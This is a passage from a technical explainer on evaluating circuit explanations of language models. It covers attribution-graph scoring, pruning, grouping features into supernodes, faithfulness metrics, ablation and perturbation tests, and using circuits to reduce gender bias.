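Let $A$ be the matrix of these shares, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each source. Then $A^2$ holds the strengths of all paths with two edges, $A^3$ those with three, and so on. The total influence of every node on every other is

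$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum comes to an end because the graph has no loops.

Take a small graph with one token, two features ($f_1$ and $f_2$), two error nodes ($e_1$ and $e_2$) and one logit:

| Node | Shares of its input | Influence on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.6 from $f_1$, 0.3 from $f_2$, 0.1 from $e_1$ | |
| $f_2$ | 0.5 from $f_1$, 0.5 from the token | 0.3 |
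| $f_1$ | 0.75 from the token, 0.25 from $e_2$ | 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75 |
| Token | None | 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.7125 |
| $e_1$ | None | 0.1 |
| $e_2$ | None | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 |

The influence of $f_1$ is larger than its direct edge to the logit because it also acts through $f_2$.

A node's influence is the probability that a random walk passes through it. The walk starts at the logit and goes backwards, choosing each incoming edge with a probability equal to its share.

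### Scoring what the graph leaves unexplained

The walk ends either at a token or at an error node, which represents computation the explanation doesn't cover. The replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at a token, which is 0.7125 here. The remaining 0.2875 is the combined influence of the two error nodes.

The completeness score is more lenient. It is the share of incoming edges that come from features or tokens, with each edge weighted by the influence of the node it leads into. If the logit itself has a weight of 1, the score for this graph is

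$$\frac{1 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 1}{1 + 0.75 + 0.3} = \frac{1.7625}{2.05} \approx 0.86$$

Completeness is the proportion of steps in the walk that don't land on an error node. A path that passes through two features and then reaches an error node counts partly toward completeness but not at all toward replacement.

The replacement and completeness scores can fall by very different amounts. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited single facts in Gemma-2-2B, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, and then built graphs for the edited model with a CLT trained on the original one. On prompts about the edited facts, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 but the median completeness score fell by only about 0.06, so completeness alone would have made the damage look minor.

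Researchers calculate both scores from the graph alone, so a high score can't show that the original network works the way the graph describes.

### Cutting nodes and edges

*Circuit Tracing* prunes the graph by keeping the most influential nodes, enough to account for 80% of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share by the influence of the node it leads into, and keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98% of the total score. This usually cuts the number of nodes about 10-fold and the number of edges about 500-fold.

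Researchers score a pruned graph by counting the removed nodes as error. In the small graph, removing $f_2$ turns 0.3 of the logit's input into error and lowers the influence of $f_1$ to 0.6. The replacement score drops from 0.71 to 0.45, and completeness from 0.86 to 0.66.

On one acronym prompt, *Circuit Tracing* reports this trade-off:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness | Completeness lost per 100 nodes removed since the row above |
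|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 | |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

Removing the last 28 nodes reduces completeness about ten times as much per node as removing the first 99. The table shows no obvious place to stop removing nodes, and *Circuit Tracing* describes its default thresholds as arbitrary.

The ranking also ignores whether a node helped or hindered the answer. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the logit through one route and subtracts 2 through another. Its net effect is zero, but it can still rank near the top, because absolute values make both routes count. There is a case for keeping such a feature, since the answer would change if either route broke. But its high influence doesn't mean that it supported the answer. (In practice, influence predicts the effect of removing a feature better than its activation or its direct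 edge does.)

### Shortening the paths

Pruning doesn't shorten the paths that remain. *Circuit Tracing* measures their length as the average number of edges on a path from a token to the logit, weighted by the strength of each path. In the small graph, two-edge paths have a total strength of 0.6 and the only three-edge path has a strength of 0.1125, so the average is about 2.2 edges.

On an analogy about capital cities, the average path length was 2.3 for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths are easier to follow and less likely to be broken partway by a missing feature.

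They also improve the replacement score, because every extra step is another chance to hit an error node. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the two kinds of transcoder had nearly the same completeness, at 0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for the per-layer version. Their replacement scores were much further apart, at 0.61 and 0.37. A rough calculation with the path lengths above gives similar figures:

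$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60, \qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$$

The lengths come from a different prompt, so the close match is partly luck, but path length could plausibly explain most of the gap.

But shorter paths can be misleading if the CLT skips steps that the original model takes, as it may have done with Copenhagen and Denmark.

### Grouping features by hand

Even 55 nodes are a lot to keep in mind, and many of them do nearly the same thing. *Circuit Tracing* examined twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The CLT had many features that promote "during", each active in only some contexts, and larger CLTs had more specialised ones.

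Some of this splitting may come from the training method rather than the model. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data drawn from two clusters, in which 1,000 randomly constructed features scored better on the usual combination of accuracy and sparsity than the best possible set of two. Training that rewards this combination can therefore favour many narrow features even when the data have only two underlying ones.

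Researchers shorten circuit explanations by building supernodes, groups of features that they treat as one node because the features play the same role on the prompt. There is no single rule for grouping features. The *Circuit Tracing* team grouped features that respond to similar text, promote similar tokens, or have similar edges, depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate. They generally wanted the features in a group to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction.

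Grouping features into supernodes takes a lot of judgement. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one supernode contains features for the name "Michael", a feature for the full name, and features for other celebrities. It also contains a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. Including that feature is reasonable, since it was active on Jordan's name and may have helped produce "basketball". But a reader who sees only the supernode's label wouldn't guess that the feature was there.

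The edges between features also have to become edges between groups. For a source group $S$ and a target group $T$, the weight is

$$w_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} x_t \sum_{s \in S} A_{ts}}{\sum_{t \in T} x_t}$$

where $A_{ts}$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from $s$, and $x_t$ is the share that comes from outside $T$. Suppose $T$ has two features. One gets 80% of its input from outside the group, including 60% from $S$. The other gets 20% from outside, including 10% from $S$. The edge has a weight of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5, compared with 0.35 for a plain average. The formula gives more weight to the features through which information enters the group.

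### Automating the grouping

*Circuit Tracing* tried clustering features by their decoder vectors and by their edges, but neither method produced all the groupings needed. Labelling a graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours, so others have kept trying to automate the grouping.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a language model, GPT-5 mini, to describe and group features. The model describes each feature using five pieces of text that activate it and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or drops groups that add little. Annotating a graph of 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents, and annotating one of about 585 costs about 60 cents.

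Patel and colleagues compared the automated groups with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model was given a group's description and had to pick which of ten described features belonged to the group. It was right 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% for automated groups of similar size. In a second test, it had to pick the five passages out of ten that activate a feature in the group, and it scored 82% for both human and automated groups.

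The second result is more convincing because the first test gives higher scores to groups whose members have similar descriptions, and the method builds its groups from that same similarity. A person who puts the "synergy" feature in the Michael Jordan group scores lower, even if the feature did the same job as the others in the group on that prompt.

The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely, so they contributed to the answer. However, GPT-5 mini is given the prompt and the most likely answers, which may help it produce a familiar explanation.

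The method did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to show the known steps. *Circuit Tracing* describes human researchers making a similar mistake. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which activates later features for "the sum ends in 5". The researchers mistook the first kind of feature for the second when they looked only at text examples, because a 5 tends to follow in both cases. Merging the two kinds would remove a step of the calculation from the explanation. Patel and colleagues point out that their method ignores each feature's layer, position and edges, which could help separate them.

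In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) rely on activations instead of descriptions. (Their "probes" are extra prompts, not classifiers.) For each graph, a language model writes four or five short prompts about the concepts involved. Fixed rules then assign each feature a role based on where it is most active across those prompts. One feature in the Dallas graph was most active on "is", which could have meant it detects that word. On the other prompts, it was most active on whichever word came just before "capital" ("is", "the" or "as"), so the rules labelled it "say capital".

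For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo compared their graph with one that a person had annotated:

| | Features grouped | Supernodes | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe prompting | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Human annotation | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Grouping is partly an alternative to pruning. The automated version has over 20 times as many features as the human version but only three more ideas, and it accounts for much more of the graph. The 21 features in the human version still seem well chosen. Birardi and Paulo tried to make the model answer "Austin" to questions about cities in the other 49 states by suppressing each city's own groups and amplifying the groups for Dallas, Texas and Austin. This worked for 40 states with the automated Dallas groups and for 38 with the human ones.

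The method's success varies by topic. Similar swaps succeeded for 78% of pairs in questions about which author created a fictional character, but for only 19% in questions about painters.

Friedman and Song describe a third method, ADAG, which groups units by which input tokens affect them and which outputs they affect. This is closer to grouping units by a shared role, though a language model still writes the labels.

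When labels take little work to produce, researchers can also search for interesting explanations without a particular question in mind. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a language model pick out ten, and found two of them interesting. One snippet ends "the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma-2-2B continues with "Fork". Features about rivers were active even though the text doesn't mention water, and when Gemma wrote more, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River". They suggest that Gemma was planning ahead, but it may simply associate "North Fork" with rivers, and the graph alone isn't enough to tell which.

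### When a short explanation leaves out too much

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, chooses a verb after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". They wanted a circuit small enough to label by hand, so they set a high threshold and got 86 nodes. The circuit was easy to interpret. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect where the clause about the managers begins, and later ones promote the verb form that matches the subject.

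The circuit's faithfulness was 0.21, on the scale Arora and colleagues later used. If the full model favoured the right verb by a margin of 2, and a model with every node averaged out favoured neither verb, the circuit alone would favour the right one by 0.42. The faithfulness score is slightly inflated because Marks and colleagues left the earliest layers intact in this test.

The paper reports elsewhere that fewer than 100 nodes can explain most of the model's performance on such tasks, so the interpreted circuit did much worse than this result suggests. The larger circuits aren't fully readable either, since removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted them.

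The explanation can still be true with a score of 0.21, because the 86 nodes may do exactly what their labels suggest while other parts of the model do most of the computation. The circuit was also for a task rather than a single prediction, so its score isn't typical of single-prediction circuits. But the low score is a good reason to ask for a score whenever a circuit looks unusually tidy.

Small circuits can be useful even when incomplete. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from Pythia-70M's activations, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. According to Shi and colleagues, a person read the 67 features in the classifier's circuit and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the group it classified worst rose from 24% to 76%, while switching off 55 random features didn't help. This worked because the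 circuit only had to include the features that carried gender, and the person knew what to look for.

*Circuit Tracing* doesn't measure the sufficiency of its simplified diagrams, such as the one for the DAG acronym. It says the diagrams deliberately leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as features that recognise a maths problem as a maths problem. That is a fair reason not to expect a high score, but without any score, readers can't tell a diagram that omits dull parts from one that omits important ones. The human annotation of the Dallas prompt, a similar kind of diagram, gives some idea of what such a score might be. Its replacement score is 0.30, so most of the influence on the answer comes from outside the diagram.

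A better way to leave out the uninteresting parts of an explanation is to ask a narrower question. *Circuit Tracing* suggests comparing related prompts and dropping the features that are active on all of them. The reader then knows what the explanation omits, as with a contrast input.

### The smallest circuit that works

In principle, researchers could avoid arbitrary thresholds by looking for a minimal sufficient circuit, which reproduces the output and has nothing left to remove. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four meanings of "nothing left to remove". To illustrate them, suppose five components contribute 3, 2, 1, −3 and 0 to an output of 3, and a circuit is sufficient if its contributions also add up to 3.

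| Circuit | Kind of minimality | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, −3, 0 | Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the components (here, the 3) breaks the circuit |
| 3, 2, 1, −3 | Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it |
| 2, 1 | Subset-minimal | Removing any component or group of components breaks it |
| 3 | Cardinally minimal | No sufficient circuit has fewer components |

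Removing any one of the circuit's four components changes the output, but removing together the three that contribute 2, 1 and −3 leaves it unchanged. Testing components one at a time can therefore miss a much shorter circuit.

The shortest circuit that reproduces a model's output isn't necessarily the most accurate account of how the model produced it. For example, if four active components contribute 3, 2, 1 and −3, the last three cancel out and the output is 3. A circuit containing only the first component reproduces that output but omits the other three. A circuit containing only the second and third also reproduces it, but is a different explanation.

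Some of these circuits are also much harder to find than others. If a network's edges are removed one by one until none are left, at some point removing a single edge must make the remaining circuit insufficient, because the full network is sufficient and the empty one isn't. The circuit just before that point is quasi-minimal. Testing the halfway point, and then repeatedly halving the range that contains such a point, finds one among the 386,713 edges of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in 19 tests. The resulting circuit could still contain nearly the whole network.

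Researchers could get a locally minimal circuit by trying to remove each edge in turn and starting again after every success. For the same model, this could take up to about 75 billion tests. To find the smallest circuit by brute force, they would have to test every combination of edges, and even 50 edges have about a million billion.

Cleverer methods may do better than brute force, but there are limits. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, a talk about understanding minds and neural networks through their circuits, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) presented proofs that the task is computationally hard even without the practical obstacles. They also proved that it is hard to approximate, so accepting a nearly optimal answer doesn't avoid the problem. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025)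 applies this kind of analysis to specific searches, including the search for the smallest circuit that is sufficient on one input.

Results of this kind usually show that no efficient method can work for every possible network, given standard assumptions in computer science. Trained networks may be easier than the worst case. In practice, researchers use approximate scores and thresholds, which don't guarantee anything about the circuit's size. When Wu and Barez find a circuit with 5,000 edges, a circuit with 500 might have done just as well.

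## Testing whether the explanation is right

A circuit, however short, is a hypothesis about how the network produced its answer. Its parts may be insufficient to produce that answer, unnecessary for it, or mislabelled. Each possibility needs its own test. It makes sense to start with the easiest, which is checking whether the circuit can reproduce the answer, because there is little point in labelling a circuit that can't.

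### Running the circuit alone

The cheapest test is to run the circuit alone, with contrast activations everywhere else, and see how much the target changes.

The usual way to report the result is the normalised faithfulness score (NFS). Let $m$ be the target for the full model on the original prompt, $m'$ the target for the full model on the contrast input, and $c$ the target for the circuit on the original prompt:

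$$\mathrm{NFS} = \frac{c - m'}{m - m'}$$

As before, 1 means a match with the full model, and 0 means no better than the contrast input. Wu and Barez found this score unreliable on exam questions, which is why they used normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF) in their search among paraphrases:

$$\mathrm{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{m - c}{m - m'}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

They compare the two scores on three MMLU marketing questions. Here the target is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones, and the contrast input again leaves out the question.

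| Question | Edges in circuit | Model ($m$) | Contrast ($m'$) | Circuit ($c$) | NFS | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.17 | 0 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.53 | 0 |

(These scores come from the rounded values in the table. Wu and Barez report slightly different ones, such as 2.15 for the first NFS and 0.68 for the second NDF, presumably from unrounded values.)

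For question 1, the calculations are

$$\mathrm{NFS} = \frac{0.10 + 0.16}{-0.04 + 0.16} = \frac{0.26}{0.12} \approx 2.17, \qquad \mathrm{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\frac{0.14}{0.12},\ 1\right) = 0$$

The model gives the right option slightly less probability than the average wrong one, and the circuit gives it more. The circuit has therefore failed to reproduce the model's behaviour, but an NFS above 2 could be mistaken for a great success. The score is this high because it is calculated by dividing by the small gap between the model and the contrast. The circuit misses the model's value by 0.14, and if the gap had been 0.01 instead of 0.12, the same miss would have given an NFS of 15.

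On question 2, the gap is negative because the model favours the right option more strongly without the question than with it. This reverses the scale, so a circuit that favours the right option less than the model does scores above 1.

Averaging can hide these problems. The three NFS values average 0.67, which looks reasonably good, but none of them is close to 1. Wu and Barez averaged NFS over 152 astronomy questions and found that it still fluctuated widely.

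NDF avoids such extreme scores and treats a circuit that overshoots the model the same as one that falls short. But in question 2, it divides the circuit's distance from the model (0.08) by the distance between the model and the contrast (0.22). This is an odd scale when the model did better on the contrast input, because there was no lost performance for the circuit to recover. The same 0.08 would give an NDF of 0.33 with the model-contrast gap from question 1, and 0.81 with the gap from question 3. The circuit also contains about 65% of the network's edges, so even its actual NDF of 0.64 isn't impressive.

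A high NDF also doesn't guarantee that the circuit gives the same answer as the model. Suppose a question has two options and the target is the probability of the right one minus that of the wrong one. If the target is 0.05 for the model, −0.40 for the contrast and −0.05 for the circuit, the NDF is 0.78, but the model picks the right option and the circuit picks the wrong one. It is worth reporting the three raw values and the circuit's answer next to any normalised score.

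### Checking the model's mistakes

People often want an explanation because the model got something wrong, but a circuit can match the model well on average without reproducing any of its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested four circuits for the John-and-Mary task (IOI) in GPT-2 Small, one found by hand and three by automated methods. They replaced all activations outside each circuit with average values. The circuits then gave the same answer as the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong.

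There are only two names to choose from, so a coin toss would match half of the model's errors. The circuits did worse because they usually gave the right name where the model had given the wrong one. The hand-found circuit had a normalised faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors.

This failure barely affects average scores because the mistakes are so rare. GPT-2 Small made 225 mistakes on one test set of 26,000 prompts. A circuit that always gave the right name would have agreed with the model more than 99% of the time without explaining any of the mistakes.

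Part of the problem is that models tend to make mistakes on close calls, where a small difference between the circuit and the model can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that were equally close. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of hard science questions, restricting the comparison in this way lowered the circuit's agreement with the model on correct answers from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% for errors, so closeness explains the gap there. On IOI, however, the gap remained for every circuit they tested.

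They also improved the hand-found circuit by adding attention heads at particular token positions, choosing 63 additions from 3,574 candidates. On the 26,000 prompts, the circuit's agreement with the full model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% where the model was wrong, and fell by only 0.41 percentage points where it was right. Random additions of a similar kind didn't do as well, and neither did simply shifting the output towards the wrong name. The original circuit had evidently left out parts of the network that matter mainly when the model makes mistakes.

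A circuit for a single prediction, unlike a circuit for a task, has only one answer to reproduce, so it is easy to check. But the measure used has to be specific enough to identify that answer. If a model picks option C when the right answer is A, comparing A's score with the average of the other options can't show whether the circuit also picks C.

### Changing the replacement values

The result of running a circuit alone also depends on what replaces the rest of the network. Zhang and colleagues scored the same four IOI circuits with three replacements: average activations, activations from a prompt with three different names, and constants that they trained to keep the output close to the full model's.

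| Circuit | Size | Averages | Contrast prompt | Trained constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning (trains a mask over the edges) | about 260 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

A score of 1 is perfect. With averages, the hand-found circuit looks almost perfect and Edge Pruning gives the worst circuit of the four. With activations from a contrast prompt, the two swap places.

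Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, had already warned about this. They list six choices that go into such a test:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to replace nodes, edges or whole paths
- which values to use as replacements
- which token positions to change
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a contrast run
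- whether to change the circuit or everything else

A survey of seven earlier studies found that no two had made the same testing choices. The researchers who found the IOI circuit specified it edge by edge but tested it by replacing whole nodes, which changes the input to every later component.

The result of a test can depend on whether it destroys or restores a signal. A researcher can paste the circuit's original activations into a run on a contrasting prompt and see whether the original answer returns. But those activations also reach later components outside the circuit, and these may help restore the answer. The researcher can avoid this by keeping the original prompt and replacing the edges outside the circuit, so that information about the prompt can reach the output only through the circuit.

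Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of replacement partly determines the task the circuit has to perform. For example, averages over IOI sentences still contain whatever those sentences share, so the circuit doesn't need the parts that handle ordinary grammar. On this view, no single column in the table is the correct one. For a single prediction, the natural replacement is the contrast input that defined the question, since the circuit is supposed to explain why the model's output differs between the two inputs. Repeating the test with a second contrast input can show whether the score depends on that choice.

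The choice of replacement can also change which circuit looks best. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that ranking circuits by faithfulness sometimes placed a worse circuit above a better one, even when the two were the same size and were found by the same method. The replacement affected how often this happened and how severe the errors were.

Causal scrubbing is a stricter test. It replaces each activation with one from another input that is equivalent according to the explanation. If a head supposedly carries only the fact that the first name appears twice, swapping in its activation from another sentence with that property should make no difference. Causal scrubbing can therefore refute claims about what a component does, whereas the tests above only check which components matter. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that meeting just one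 of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder than passing a test that uses average activations.

### Benchmarks for discovery methods

A researcher also has to choose a method for finding circuits, and benchmarks can help with that. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, described in *MIB* (2025), scores methods over a range of circuit sizes so that the result doesn't depend on one threshold. If $f(C_k)$ is the normalised faithfulness of a circuit with a share $k$ of the network's edges, its two scores are

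$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits do better at the task. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0 when circuits of every size match the model exactly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on the benchmark, suggests using CPR to find the parts that make a model good at a task and CMD to explain everything the model does, including undesirable behaviour. CMD is therefore more relevant to explaining a prediction. NDF is a version of CMD for one circuit.

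But CMD can also be misleading. Suppose five components contribute 2, −2, 1, 1 and 1 to an output of 3, and two methods add them to the circuit one at a time. The table approximates each integral by averaging over the five circuit sizes.

| Order | Faithfulness as the circuit grows | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effect first (2, −2, 1, 1, 1) | 0.67, 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Most helpful first (2, 1, 1, 1, −2) | 0.67, 1, 1.33, 1.67, 1 | 1.13 | 0.27 |

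The first method correctly treats the −2 as one of the two most important components, but it scores worse on both measures. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) makes this objection to CMD, and it seems right when a circuit is large enough to include the component that opposes the answer but too small to include the ones that outweigh it.

A method's good benchmark score is also weak evidence that any one circuit it finds is right. Wu and Barez chose EAP-IG because it had done best on this benchmark, but it failed to find small, faithful circuits for individual exam questions.

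### Removing the circuit

A circuit may reproduce the model's answer without being necessary for it. To test this, researchers replace the activations in the circuit and leave the rest of the network intact. If the answer doesn't change, the circuit isn't necessary.

Random circuits of the same size serve as a control for both tests. Running them alone shows how high a score any circuit of that size would get, and removing them shows how much damage any removal of that size would do.

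A good circuit should easily beat random ones when run alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges, and every circuit beat all 100. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because small random circuits rarely connect the input to the output. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a random set of 5,000 edges has about a 1 in 460,000 chance of containing every edge of a particular three-edge route. This test rules out the worst explanations, but a mediocre circuit could pass it. A harder test would compare the proposed circuit with circuits that differ from it in only some of their edges.

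Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, looked for the parts of three open models that copy an answer from a supplied document. They edited the documents so that the models couldn't rely on memory, for instance by putting Seattle's Space Needle in New York. When they ran random circuits for comparison, the probability of the right answer fell to between 0.045 and 0.081. They also tested the models on three public datasets that they hadn't used to find the circuit, and removing the real circuit lowered accuracy more than removing a random one. Because the datasets were new, this is good evidence that the circuit matters for copying answers in general.

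*Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) found an even clearer contrast in a model that scores how useful pieces of data are. Setting the circuit's activations to zero reduced the correlation between the original and new scores to below 0.1, while doing the same to random circuits left it above 0.89.

When Wu and Barez removed their circuits for exam questions, NDF fell to about 0.1–0.2, roughly the score of a random circuit run alone. This suggests that the model needed something in those circuits. However, removing circuits found by the other methods they tried gave similarly low scores, even for circuits that did badly when run alone. Removing a few important edges can break an answer, so this test doesn't show that a circuit is complete.

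A correct explanation can also fail the test. When researchers disable the heads that normally copy a name in GPT-2 Small, backup heads copy it instead, so the answer may stay the same even though the disabled heads produced it in the original run. *Circuit Tracing* makes a similar point about mechanisms that work in parallel, none of which may be strictly necessary. An unchanged answer is therefore a reason to check whether other components became more active after the removal before rejecting the circuit.

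### Perturbing a named part

The tests so far evaluate a circuit as a set of parts, without using the parts' labels. A label such as "ends in 6" suggests what should happen when someone changes only that part.

*Circuit Tracing* tests this on the sum 36 + 59, which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers with 95. In the attribution graph, one set of routes computes the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum, and the two results combine at the end. If this is right, suppressing the features for "ends in 6" should disrupt the last digit without changing the estimate of the sum's size. To suppress a group of features, the researchers set each one to the negative of its original value.

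The later last-digit features weakened, the size features stayed mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98 with high confidence. Suppressing the features for the rough size of the two numbers weakened the size routes but not the last-digit ones. These results are good evidence that the two sets of routes are largely separate.

The graph correctly predicted which digit would change, but one possible explanation of why it changed to 8 failed a second test. With the 6 suppressed, the model might add the remaining 9 to itself, and 9 + 9 ends in 8. If so, suppressing "ends in 9" should leave 6 + 6 and give 92, but Haiku answered 91. The explanation would have looked very convincing if the researchers had tried only the first perturbation. *Circuit Tracing* reports the second result and warns readers not to take the arithmetic too seriously.

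Predictions that something *won't* change also test an explanation. The graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" has one route to the answer from the name and another from the words "plays" and "sport". If the routes are parallel, suppressing one should weaken the answer but have little effect on the other route. *Circuit Tracing* found this pattern whichever route was suppressed.

Basu and colleagues found separate circuits for answering from a document and answering from memory. They then took questions that the model answered from memory because the document's answer was implausible, and predicted that intervening on the circuits would make it give the document's answer instead. When they averaged out the most important MLPs in the memory circuit, the model switched to the document's answer on 68% of the questions. When they instead strengthened attention to the answer's position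 in the document, it switched on 92%. The 68% result is arguably better evidence, because strengthening attention to the answer partly supplies the model's output.

Some results in *Circuit Tracing* are less informative than they look, because the method nearly guarantees them. Suppose the graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting the answer. The researchers hold the attention weights fixed when they suppress A, so A's direct effect on B comes from the same fixed weights they used to draw the edge. B is therefore almost certain to weaken. Whether C and the answer also change is a better test of the explanation.

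The researchers also had to choose how to carry out each perturbation:

- They usually changed whole groups of features. This makes an effect easier to detect, but it can't show that every feature in the group has the role on the label.
- A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so they had to pick a range of layers to change. In the acronym example, they chose the range with the largest effect on the answer, which makes the reported effects a best case.
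- Setting a feature to zero often wasn't enough to change the answer. Setting it to the negative of its value takes away twice its original contribution. For one group in the acronym graph, that had only a minor effect, and a clear one appeared when they multiplied the activation by −5, which takes away six times the original contribution.

*Circuit Tracing* defends the strong perturbations because features capture only part of each mechanism, so a researcher has to overcompensate for what they miss. That is plausible, but then the size of an effect isn't very meaningful. The pattern of which parts change and which don't is better evidence, especially if it holds over a range of strengths and layers.

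### Checking the whole graph

Researchers choose which parts of a graph to perturb, and they may choose the ones most likely to give the expected result. *Circuit Tracing* therefore includes two broader checks.

For 20 prompts, the researchers removed every feature in the graph, one at a time, and recorded how much the activation of each later feature changed in the original model. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The average rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph put all the pairs in the right order.

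This is fairly strong support for using the graph to decide which features matter to each other. But the comparison used absolute values, so a feature that excites another in the graph and inhibits it in the model would still count as a success. Some of the agreement also comes from the direct effects that the method nearly guarantees.

The other check is whether the local replacement model responds to a perturbation in the same way as the original model. The researchers perturbed both models in the same way, with attention fixed, and compared how their activations changed. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two changes was about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees), though an appendix gives a range of 0.6 to 0.8 for the largest transcoder.

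The normalised squared error was about 0.4. Two changes of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would have an error of exactly

$$2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

so the error after one layer is about what the difference in direction alone would produce. Over later layers the errors grew substantially. The direction got gradually worse, and the size of the changes could become wildly wrong, possibly because the replacement model keeps its normalisation fixed. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction, even though they reconstruct the model's normal activations better.

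The worked examples are easier tests than the broader check, which helps explain the apparent conflict between their successful perturbations and these results. The examples use selected groups of features and favourable layer ranges, and they only require the right parts to go up or down, while the broader check compares every activation. A reasonable conclusion is that the graphs are fairly reliable about which features affect each other, but much less reliable about the exact result of a change many layers later.

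### Whether the explanation is useful

An accurate explanation should help people change the model's behaviour. Wu and Barez tested this on gender bias in GPT-2 Small, using prompts such as "The doctor said that", after which the model strongly prefers "he" to "she". From 986 prompts, they took the 50 with the strongest bias and found ten circuits for each. They then kept the 32 prompts whose best circuit had an NDF above 0.8.

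For each prompt, they used sparse autoencoders to find gender-related features in the most and least faithful of the ten circuits, then set those features to zero. The table shows the average reduction in bias.

| Measure of bias | Most faithful circuit | Least faithful circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in logits | 0.810 | 0.234 |
| Difference in probability | 0.063 | 0.011 |
| Difference in logits, per feature removed | 0.073 | 0.014 |

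The last row matters because a circuit could do well just by containing more gender features. The faithful circuits also led to features with larger individual effects. This is decent evidence that NDF measures something useful.

However, the practical effect was small. The bias initially averaged 0.542 in probability, and removing the features from the best circuits reduced it by only about 12%. The improvement looks larger when measured in logits.

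Keeping only prompts with at least one very faithful circuit could also have exaggerated the difference. Wu and Barez therefore ran a second comparison on all 50 prompts, using one circuit per prompt. Removing gender features reduced the bias by 0.912 logits for the 27 circuits with an NDF above 0.8, and by 0.320 for the other 23. The first group started with slightly more bias (3.4 logits versus 3.1), but this gap is too small to explain the result.

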